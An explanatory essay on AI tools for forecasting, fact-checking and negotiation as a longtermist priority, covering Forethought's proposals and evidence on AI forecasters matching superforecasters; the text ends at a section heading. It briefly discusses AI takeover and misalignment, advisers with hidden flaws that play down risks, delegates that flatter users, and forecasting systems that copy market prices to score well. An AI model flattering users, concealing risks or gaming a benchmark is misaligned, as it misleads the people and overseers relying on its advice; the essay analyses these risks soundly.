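# AI Tools for Reasoning and Collective Decisions as a Longtermist Priority

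## What are these tools, and who proposes building them?

AI tools for reasoning and collective decisions are computer programs that help people work out what is true, what is likely to happen and what they can agree on. Most are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some already exist, such as systems that estimate the probability of election results and wars, bots that write corrections beneath social-media posts, and programs that draft statements a divided group might accept. Others have only been outlined. People want these tools for ordinary reasons, such as better journalism and shorter meetings. But a small group of researchers and funders claims that having them ready before people must make the hardest decisions about advanced AI is one of the best ways to improve the far future.

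### The ideas behind the proposal

The larger claim comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further view that far-future effects are the main consideration in many of today's most important decisions. Many longtermists worry most about existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins most of its long-run potential. Examples include extinction and a permanent worldwide tyranny.

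They expect much of that risk to fall in the AI transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it. One danger is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Another is bad judgement in the decisions people must make along the way. A government might misread the danger, or understand it and still fail to get its rivals to slow down too.

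The proposed response is a case of differential acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. This is half of a broader idea, "differential technological development", which also includes holding dangerous technologies back. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) traces that name to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but adds that the concept did not begin there. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research nonprofit Forethought, focus only on acceleration. They reason that anyone can build a useful tool, whereas slowing a technology down requires wide agreement and sets the people who advocate slowing it against everyone who wants it.

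### Two families of tools

An epistemic tool is an AI tool that helps people find out what is true or likely. Suppose someone reads online that a new data centre has polluted a town's water supply. In one of the mock-ups in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a small card appears beside the claim, with a note that farming contaminated the water and a link to the evidence. One AI system would write the note. Another would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find it helpful, so that the card could appear quickly, and readers' ratings would later be used to check the prediction. The design is based on Community Notes on the social network X, where a correction appears only if people across the political spectrum rate it as helpful. Bots were already writing some of those notes by late 2025.

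A coordination tool helps groups with different interests to deliberate, negotiate, or check that everyone keeps an agreement. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) suggests setting the office thermostat as a low-stakes first trial. Each colleague tells an AI delegate what temperature they want and how much they care. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediating program, which can take private information into account (such as a colleague's illness) without passing it on. Each delegate proposes a setting to its colleague and explains why a better deal was hard to get. Two AI companies could in principle use the same design to negotiate a joint slowdown, but Forethought judges that the security this would need does not yet exist, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve a person's deeper interests rather than simply please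 them.

The main proposals in each family are these:

| Tool | Family | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Epistemic | Give the probability of an event, or of an event if a certain policy goes ahead |
| Fact-checker | Epistemic | Add sourced context to misleading claims where people read them |
| Reliability tracker | Epistemic | Score a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises |
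| Provenance tracer | Epistemic | Follow a claim back through its citations to the original data |
| Aid to moral reasoning | Epistemic | Help people think through ethical questions |
| Facilitator | Coordination | Interview the members of a group privately, map where they differ and draft a proposal |
| Negotiator | Coordination | Search for deals that all parties would accept |
| Arbitrator | Coordination | Settle disputes cheaply, under rules both sides agreed to beforehand |
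| Verifier | Coordination | Check compliance with an agreement without exposing the parties' secrets |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also list a third cluster, "risk-targeted" applications, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the main article their appendices accompany. These include automated research into AI safety, better information security, and systems that watch for pandemic pathogens. Each works directly on one particular danger, whereas epistemic and coordination tools are supposed to improve whatever decisions people face, including decisions about dangers that nobody has yet identified. The longtermist case examined below concerns these more general tools. Forethought matches the three clusters to three steps in handling any threat: seeing it, agreeing on a strategy, and carrying the strategy out.

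The line between general and risk-targeted tools is not always clear. A system for verifying compliance with a treaty on AI development, for example, is a coordination tool aimed at a single risk. Research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check normally counts as AI safety, but it also matters for epistemic tools, because an AI adviser is of limited use if people cannot extract the information it has or tell whether its answers reflect that information.

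### How the idea took shape

People wanted to improve important decisions before these tools existed. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, first published *Improving decision making in key institutions* in 2017. Jess Whittlestone wrote the original, and the organisation has since revised it. The article's remedies mostly rely on people rather than software. Forecasting tournaments had identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, might pool knowledge scattered among many people. The article also covers structured group procedures such as the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and which moves a panel towards consensus through repeated rounds of questions.

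80,000 Hours had doubts about this because forecasters had made most of their progress on well-defined questions about the near future, and nobody had shown that they could do much better than chance on vaguer questions more than a few years out. It was also unknown how much a large institution's decisions would improve with better forecasts, and bureaucracies tend to resist practices that take effort now for abstract benefits later.

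Expense was another obstacle, and AI has reduced it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to work on a problem. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on the traditional kinds of forecasting question. Cheaper forecasts do not resolve the older doubts about long-range questions and about whether institutions would listen.

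The researcher Lukas Finnveden put AI at the centre of the idea in January 2024 with *Project ideas* (2024), a list that Forethought now hosts. Finnveden argued that thorough investigation could take much less work with AI. AI could also be easier to test than a human expert, because developers can control what a system has seen and then try it on questions whose answers are new to it. With enough progress on alignment, people might even trust an AI system's motives more than they trust one another's. Finnveden was just as concerned that AI could make people's reasoning worse. It might become better than any human at persuasion, or people might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant and so never learn that they were wrong. Finnveden also thinks most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from people underestimating a danger that turns out to be real,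 because very few people want an AI system to seize power. If that is right, sound and trusted advice about the danger would reduce that risk.

In August 2024 Finnveden followed the list with an essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, which divides the work into two categories. The first is raising the epistemic capabilities of AI systems, meaning how good they are at finding things out. The second is spreading what they find and getting people to trust it as much as it deserves, but no more. Accuracy and trust do not always go together. A health ministry might ignore an AI system that correctly predicts the course of an epidemic, or it might do real damage by believing a mediocre system with a good reputation.

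Finnveden cares about relative progress in AI capabilities. AI systems should become better at persuading people of true claims than of claims in general, and better at understanding and predicting the world than at building new technologies that might go wrong. Developers should also be able to use what a system knows for their own ends at least as well as the system can for any ends of its own. The work includes measuring these abilities, since a good benchmark gives developers a target and shows outsiders what the systems can do. One suggested project is to have AI write many forecasting questions and later look up the outcomes, which would produce a lot of data for training and testing. Another is "past-casting", which means training a model only on text from before a certain date and then asking it to predict what came next. This is harder than it sounds because publishers update old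 web pages, so a page dated before the cutoff may contain later information.

The proposals on spread and trust concern institutions more than engineering. Finnveden wants independent evaluators to publish how often popular AI systems state falsehoods and how often they tell different audiences contradictory things. Bodies with different political loyalties should each be able to check whether an AI research method is sound. The law might forbid paying a developer for an AI system that speaks well of the payer. Finnveden does not rank trust below capabilities, and attributes the essay's greater number of pages on capabilities to how it came to be written.

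Later work has given trust more weight. Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that the main limit on epistemic tools two years earlier was the quality of AI models, and that it is now a shortage of people putting serious effort into building them. Forethought expects that shortage to ease too as AI takes over more of the development work. The hard part would then be getting people to trust the right tools, and keeping the tools truthful on questions whose answers are hard to check.

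In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt widened the proposal from knowledge, which Finnveden had written about, to include negotiation, treaty verification and the rest of the coordination family. They argued that even small speed-ups could matter if they changed which capability came first. 80,000 Hours returned to the subject that September with a profile by Zershaaneh Qureshi, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which keeps the two general families and moves risk-targeted tools to a note. The profile is noticeably less enthusiastic than its main source. Qureshi calls the field immature and suggests that a few hundred people work on it for now, whereas Forethought would like about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk to make it a focus.

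In December 2025, Forethought began describing specific products in the hope that someone would build them. An overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), lists nineteen. Several are more personal than anything in the earlier articles, such as a "guardian angel" that runs in the background and warns its user before they do something they might regret. The designs come with rough estimates of feasibility, but they are not evidence that the products would work as described.

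### Who is paying, and who else is interested

The proposal's main advocates know one another's work well. 80,000 Hours says its profile draws extensively on Forethought's article, so their agreement should not count as two separate assessments. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the appendices. In 2025 it also ran the twelve-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which paid stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to people starting pilot projects. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and a past funder of 80,000 Hours, has invited proposals on AI for forecasting and for sound reasoning, and planned to award around $8–10 million in that round. It expected to fund more forecasting projects because it was more confident about that area.

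People outside longtermist circles are also interested in these tools. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (November 2026) that the Laude Institute had given a Cornell team a multiyear award to help communities manage public discussion and to test the AI systems that take part in it. At Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* from the observation that language models already shape what people know, often in place of search engines. This outside interest is some evidence that the tools are valuable, but it also weakens the longtermist case for them, since tools that others want to build anyway need less help from longtermists.

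### Three questions for the proposal

The case for making these tools a priority needs a favourable answer to each of three questions.

Forecasting tools are fairly easy to evaluate because their predictions can be checked against events, but there is no comparable independent way to check moral advice. A tool that performs well in a trial must still reach decision-makers and improve their decisions.

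The value of a deliberate effort to build these tools depends on its counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier a tool arrives than it would have without the effort. Traders will pay for good forecasts whatever longtermists do, but 80,000 Hours sees much less commercial demand for tools that help people reason about ethics.

80,000 Hours guesses that these tools do more good than harm, because it thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation and few from malice. Forethought is warier about coordination tools, because a confidential channel that lets rivals make peace would also let companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. It is also unsure about epistemic tools. *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, also from 2026, says AI could leave people's understanding of the world much better or much worse than it has ever been. Forethought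 expects early changes in either direction to reinforce themselves, since people who reason badly are also worse at noticing which tools would help them reason well.

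## Why would better decisions now matter for the very long run?

The longtermist argument for these tools has four premises. First, the AI transition will force people to make choices that are hard to reverse. Second, many of the bad outcomes would be mistakes that the people in charge did not want. Third, better information and coordination would prevent some of those mistakes. Fourth, the effects would last for a very long time. The argument needs all four, because a preventable mistake matters little to the far future if later generations can easily undo it, and a permanent disaster that somebody caused on purpose is no argument for better forecasts.

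### Choices that are hard to reverse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the fullest defence of the first premise. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably follow in under ten years, while people and institutions keep working at roughly the same speed as before. They illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

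One choice is how fast to develop AI. Governments could require developers to test AI systems before release, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that this would need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored the rule would gain on those that followed it. The forum post *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* adds that AI advisers might recommend a pause if they reasoned well enough to see that an uncontrolled explosion was dangerous.

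Another decision concerns digital minds, meaning AI systems whose interests might matter morally. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious. If lawmakers gave every copy of an AI system a vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. Giving AI systems no protection, however, might permit the mistreatment of vast numbers of beings. Legal freedoms could make an AI takeover easier, or less likely by letting AI systems pursue their goals openly.

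The division of space resources could be the most lasting choice. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that reached the rest first could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of territory beyond the solar system might be permanent. This is one of their more speculative claims, and they know of no standard analysis of it.

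Some of these choices are harder to reverse than others. A parliament can repeal a law on digital minds, at least while it still holds power, but nobody could recall a self-copying probe that had left for another star at close to the speed of light.

### Unforced errors

In an August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden claims that most of the risk of takeover, and of human extinction, comes from unforced errors, meaning avoidable mistakes that people make because they underestimate the danger. Finnveden writes that the essay's estimated probability of takeover "would more than halve" if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. People's beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, the things they consider 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time.

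Finnveden offers this as a personal judgement, without a model or data. It also describes a world in which people already have sound beliefs, and leaves open how much any tool would improve their beliefs. If half of the relevant leaders ignored a good forecaster, the world would get only part of the benefit, and perhaps very little if those were the most reckless leaders.

Some of the remaining risk would come from races. Finnveden expects a government that took the danger seriously to stop its own companies from racing, but is less sure about races between countries. A leader with accurate beliefs might still keep racing if the gap between winning and losing seemed about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. Finnveden is still fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20 per cent or more.

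Societies have made many harmful collective mistakes. 80,000 Hours lists institutions ignoring climate scientists for decades, the poor response to early warnings about Covid-19, and wars that all sides later regretted. But these examples support the second premise better than the third. Governments had the climate scientists' findings and still did too little, so more information alone would probably not have been enough. Wars can begin because rivals hide what they know or cannot commit to a deal, and a better public forecast fixes neither problem. This is one reason the proposals include coordination tools as well as epistemic ones.

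But information can sometimes make cooperation more attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if leaders understood how much wealth a well-managed transition would create, they would care less about seizing the largest share. The United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. The two options yield the same amount on average, so this preference depends on each additional share being worth less than the one before. That is true of nearly everything people want for themselves, though not of a goal such as a ruler's wish to build as many temples as possible.

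### Why the effects might last

The predictable effects of most actions shrink over time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call the general form of this idea the "washing-out hypothesis", which holds that the expected differences between actions shrink so quickly that near-term effects usually matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions, but argue that "persistent states" create an exception. These are conditions that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world might soon settle into one of several such states, some much better than others, an action that changes how likely each one is has lasting expected value.

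Extinction is the obvious example of a lasting outcome. Greaves and MacAskill also describe an authoritarian country that uses advanced AI to dominate the world. Its leader uses AI police to prevent rebellions and an AI army to rule out a coup, then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Because the successor does not age and can copy itself, the regime could last as long as civilisation does.

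"The Case for Strong Longtermism" illustrates why small changes in the odds of catastrophe can matter so much. It assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and estimates that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety and policy would avert at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, lowering the total risk by one chance in 100,000. On the paper's most cautious estimate, 100 trillion people are still to come, so the spending would save a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives for every $100. Insecticide-treated bednets, the paper's benchmark for near-term good, save about 0.025 lives per $100.

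Decision tools require more steps to achieve the same result. Suppose that $1 billion spent on them could do as much good if everything went well, but each of four steps had only a one-in-ten chance of success: the tools arrive in time, they reach the people deciding, those people follow the advice, and the advice is right. The expected value then falls ten-thousandfold, to 0.01 lives per $100, which is worse than bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the size of the future, which allows for space settlement and digital people, the tools would still do vastly more good than bednets. Whether they are a longtermist priority can therefore depend on how much weight one gives to very large and very uncertain futures. According to the forum post *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, Greaves and MacAskill count the cost-effectiveness figures, and the possible "fanaticism"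 of relying on expected value here, among the weakest points in their case.

Greaves and MacAskill make another argument that applies more directly to decision tools. If nobody yet knows a good way to help the far future, society can fund research to find one, and that research could be very valuable if later governments or donors act on the results. Better tools for reasoning would be a similar investment, and their value would depend on the same condition.

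MacAskill has since argued that outcomes other than extinction can also last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the objection that the effects of everything else fade over time. In a forum post about it, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill names several developments that could lock in the course of events, including AI-enforced institutions, a worldwide concentration of power and space settlement. He is "not very confident" that they will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them would be very valuable.

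The quality of people's reasoning might also persist. Finnveden points out that political and selfish incentives already keep public understanding well below what current technology would allow, and sees no reason to expect those incentives to disappear. In its 2026 article on the good, the bad and the ugly, Forethought claims that early changes reinforce themselves and gives examples from history. During the Scientific Revolution, better methods helped people find still better ones. Cults, by contrast, often make members cut off friends and relatives who would question the group.

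AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text from older models, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. The first widely used AI systems also shape what people expect from AI, which affects what kind they will pay for later. And users may keep trusting an early tool whether or not it is trustworthy.

Forethought concedes that other forces counteract these loops. Propagandists have always needed willing helpers, and the more they distort, the more opposition they stir up. People who have been fooled become suspicious and invent new ways to check what they hear. Both improvement and decline also have limits, because complexity and chance stop anyone from predicting everything, while personal experience and foreign news make it hard to deceive a whole population completely. Forethought answers that AI could replace the propagandists' helpers and change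 the information people receive faster than they can adapt. It also suggests that the loops may be stronger when things are getting worse than when they are improving, but has not explored this in depth.

That account is plausible, but the historical examples are all cases in which a loop succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often loops fail. The longtermist argument does not depend on them, because even a brief period of good judgement would have permanent effects if it came while governments were dividing up the solar system.

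### Five choices and one adviser

A modest improvement in decision-making could add up over several irreversible choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people must make five such choices, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The chance that all five go right is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If a tool cuts the error rate to 8 per cent, that chance rises by about seven percentage points, to 66 per cent.

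But suppose the same tool advises on all five choices and may have a flaw that users cannot detect, such as a tendency to play down certain risks. The error rate is still 8 per cent if the tool is sound, but a flawed tool raises it to 30 per cent, which leaves only a 17 per cent chance that all five choices go right.

| Adviser | All five go right | Three or more go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 59% | 0.9% |
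| Tool that is certainly sound | 66% | 0.5% |
| Tool with a 10% chance of a flaw | 61% | 2.0% |
| Tool with a 20% chance of a flaw | 56% | 3.6% |

If the aim is to get every choice right, the tool does more harm than good once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 14 per cent. At 10 per cent, it slightly improves the odds of getting every choice right but more than doubles the risk of three or more mistakes, because a single flaw can spoil several choices at once. A society that could survive one bad choice but not three would then be safer without the tool. Using several tools would help only if they had different flaws.

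MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success on one challenge to go with success on others, because a society that uses AI to reason better is less likely to fail at the others through ignorance or manipulation. Nobody has measured error rates for choices like these, so we don't know which row of the table real tools would belong in.

### If misalignment is unlikely, or AI progress is slow

The argument holds even if the risk of misalignment is low. Suppose every AI system did what its owner wanted. A dictator could then have an army that never refused an order, which no dictator has had before. Lawmakers would still need to decide what they owed to digital minds, and countries would still need rules for mining asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the Industrial Revolution, which caused many problems that had little to do with steam engines themselves. MacAskill goes further in a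 later series of essays. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argues that the best possible future is a narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at deliberately and may well miss even if it survives.

A low risk of misalignment weakens the second premise, though. Almost nobody wants AI to take over, but the people who stage a coup want it to succeed.

The argument is weaker if AI does not become transformative soon. People would have longer to notice and correct their mistakes, and companies would have longer to build the tools for ordinary commercial reasons. Better judgement would still help with pandemics, wars and everyday government, but there would be no special hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the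 kitchen door. Their example is a promise to take precautions if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Building tools would waste more than such a promise, because it takes up the time of skilled people who could be working on something else.

### Conflicting interests and bad values

The second premise is probably the easiest to dispute. Some bad outcomes happen because people stand to gain from them, even though they understand the situation. A company's directors may know that a product is dangerous and release it anyway, since they keep the profits while everyone shares the risk. Competition can make this worse. If countries that neglect safety grow faster, more careful countries may lower their standards to keep up.

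An accurate forecast would not remove those incentives. A coordination tool might, if all the competitors would be better off slowing down together. But it would not protect anyone who had no part in the negotiations, including future generations and, at least at first, digital minds. Even with excellent information, the great powers could divide the solar system in a way that satisfies all of them but is unjust to those left out.

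Better reasoning also helps people pursue bad goals. One successful power grab might be enough to cause a permanent bad outcome, so the rarity of malice is less reassuring here than elsewhere, even if malice is as rare as 80,000 Hours guesses. 80,000 Hours also recommends giving many people and institutions access to the tools so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. This is the more useful reply, but access has to be broad before a power grab happens.

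Finnveden also doubts that ignorance and self-interest are so easy to separate. People often believe what suits them, and unclear evidence lets them do so while still thinking of themselves as honest. Clearer evidence would stop some of them from doing this. It wouldn't change the minds of people who never cared what the evidence showed, but Finnveden thinks most people care somewhat. AI might also improve people's values, though this is much more speculative than forecasting. For example, it could help people imagine what their moral principles would mean in practice, or uncover the factual disagreements beneath moral ones.

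### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

Cluelessness is the worry that nobody can tell, even roughly, whether an action will make the far future better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations. In hindsight, perhaps the best thing they could have done was hasten the scientific and industrial revolutions, but that would not have occurred to them. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. People today could be making mistakes just as large.

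Greaves and MacAskill answer that a rational person can set aside some probability for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still choose the option that looks best. They also distinguish between accidental and intended effects. Going shopping on a Tuesday could change who is born centuries from now, but we have no reason to think the change would be good or bad, so such effects cancel out. Money for AI safety has an intended effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

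That reply is weaker for general decision tools. A forecasting tool can help a government avoid a war or choose when to start one, and a hidden flaw in a tool could affect many decisions. Someone could reasonably think the tools are beneficial on average and still be unable to rule out that they do harm.

However, cluelessness is partly an argument for the tools. The medieval longtermists lacked a better way of finding out what mattered, and people can work on improving reasoning without knowing the right answers beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour general improvements in decision-making because they could help even with challenges that nobody has foreseen.

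### Leaving the work to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if much wiser AI systems are coming, people should sometimes concentrate on making them safe and leave other problems to them. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, paying people to search for new drugs by hand today has little point, except for the benefits in the meantime. They also see limited value in preparing now for technologies such as nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion.

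However, some problems may arrive before the AI systems that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the wiser systems that came later. Some solutions also take time that AI cannot easily shorten, since politicians serve terms of several years and countries can spend years negotiating a treaty. A deal to share power is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because the winner will have little reason to agree to it afterwards. Finnveden thinks trust in AI advice works similarly. People may accept a method as fair before they know what it will conclude about the controversies they care about most, and reject it once they know.

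The two positions can be combined. Countries could agree to send no probes beyond the solar system for now, leaving people with better advice to decide who may settle other stars. Finnveden expects, with some reservations about alignment, that sufficiently capable AI will eventually be easy to use for this kind of advice. On that view, starting now would bring the help somewhat earlier, and the value of doing so depends on whether any irreversible choices are made in the time gained.

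## How well does AI forecast, and on which questions?

Researchers have tested forecasting more thoroughly than any other tool in either family. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best people on standard tournament questions, most of which ask whether something will happen within weeks or months. Researchers know much less about how well AI forecasts on the questions that matter most to the longtermist case, such as what a policy would change or how fast AI will progress.

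### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Suppose a bold forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90, 70 and 20 per cent, and only the first one happens. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. A cautious forecaster who said 60, 50 and 40 per cent would score 0.19. The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions, but the large miss on the second erased nearly all of that advantage.

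A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. To compare two forecasters fairly, researchers must either give them the same questions or adjust their scores for difficulty.

### Inside an AI forecaster

Most leading systems put general AI models inside a scaffold, which is software that leads a model through a task with search, prompts, several attempts and checks. In January 2026 Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described the system built by the company Cassi, which later topped the benchmark they help to run. If the question were whether two countries will sign a trade deal by June, it would work roughly like this:

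1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which issues the negotiators have yet to settle, and writes search queries.
2. The software runs the searches and collects up-to-date pages.
3. It discards pages that are irrelevant or too old.
4. Several models each make a forecast. In the run that Bastani and colleagues described, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
5. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.
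6. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the software compares this probability with the market price. Where the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, a large gain given that the best AI systems trailed superforecasters by only 0.017 at the time. But a simpler system tied with Cassi. xAI gave its Grok model search tools and a programming environment, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them.

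AI systems can also do far more research than a person has time for. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. One agent from Preseen, a forecasting company that de Neufville works with, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville once doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but says that they are now close.

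### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the only major benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from public forecasting platforms such as the prediction market Polymarket. Market questions more often concern one-off events, so they are probably a better test of judgement. AI has an advantage on dataset questions because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

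In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before calling a difference real. But a high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a small test can miss a real gap.

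AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute stresses that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. Comparing the two groups therefore requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

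### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has more recent human results. It regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, with the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

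On 1 December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals had won by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives almost no reason to think that either team was better. On a question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. The last column below converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given to what actually happened if the professionals had given it 70 per cent.

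| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither season of 2026. The bots fell further behind until mid-2025, then closed most of the gap by the next contest.

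The best individual people still outperform the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, down from nine in spring. The bots also vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so someone who picked a bot without checking its record could do much worse than the headline result suggests.

Humans and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. These placings are weaker evidence than the team contests, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions.

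### Disputes over the results

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, published shortly after the July announcement, the company objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally do better because they work in teams and revise their views as news comes in.

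This is a good reason to doubt that ForecastBench has measured superforecasters at their best. It applies less to the Metaculus contests, where the professionals are current and can talk to one another. Good Judgment cited those contests in its favour, quoting Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led "by a large margin". That was true up to mid-2025, but not in 2026.

Good Judgment also objects to the benchmark's questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records would give anyone a decent start on these. The company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data. It says it has not yet found AI that matches superforecasters on such questions, though it admits its sample is small.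 This objection doesn't make the benchmark scores wrong, but it limits what we can infer from them about the questions a cabinet or foreign ministry would ask.

A third dispute concerns the copying of market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each market question, so a system could score well by repeating it. The institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what pure copying would score on the Brier Index, which rescales Brier scores so that always saying 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Repeating the price would have scored 70.93 in August 2026. Superforecasters were 4.67 points above that score and Cassi's system was 5.67 points above, but three-quarters of leaderboard entries were at or below it.

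Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the question. Before the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these uncorrected figures fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That reason is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

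Other evidence on whether AI systems merely copy the market price is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that larger models added no more information to the price than smaller ones, whereas superforecasters added far more than the models in the one round with public human data. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the price gave more accurate results than the price alone, which would not have happened if the system had only copied the price. However, the questions were about past events, so its searches may have returned some later information.

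The objection that AI systems copy market prices matters most for questions that have no market. On market questions, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 per cent. These models lacked the search tools and scaffolds of the leading systems, so 51.5 probably understates what a system like Cassi's could score without the price. The Metaculus contests are better evidence of independent skill, although a bot might still find a relevant betting price elsewhere on the web.

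### Questions about what a policy would do

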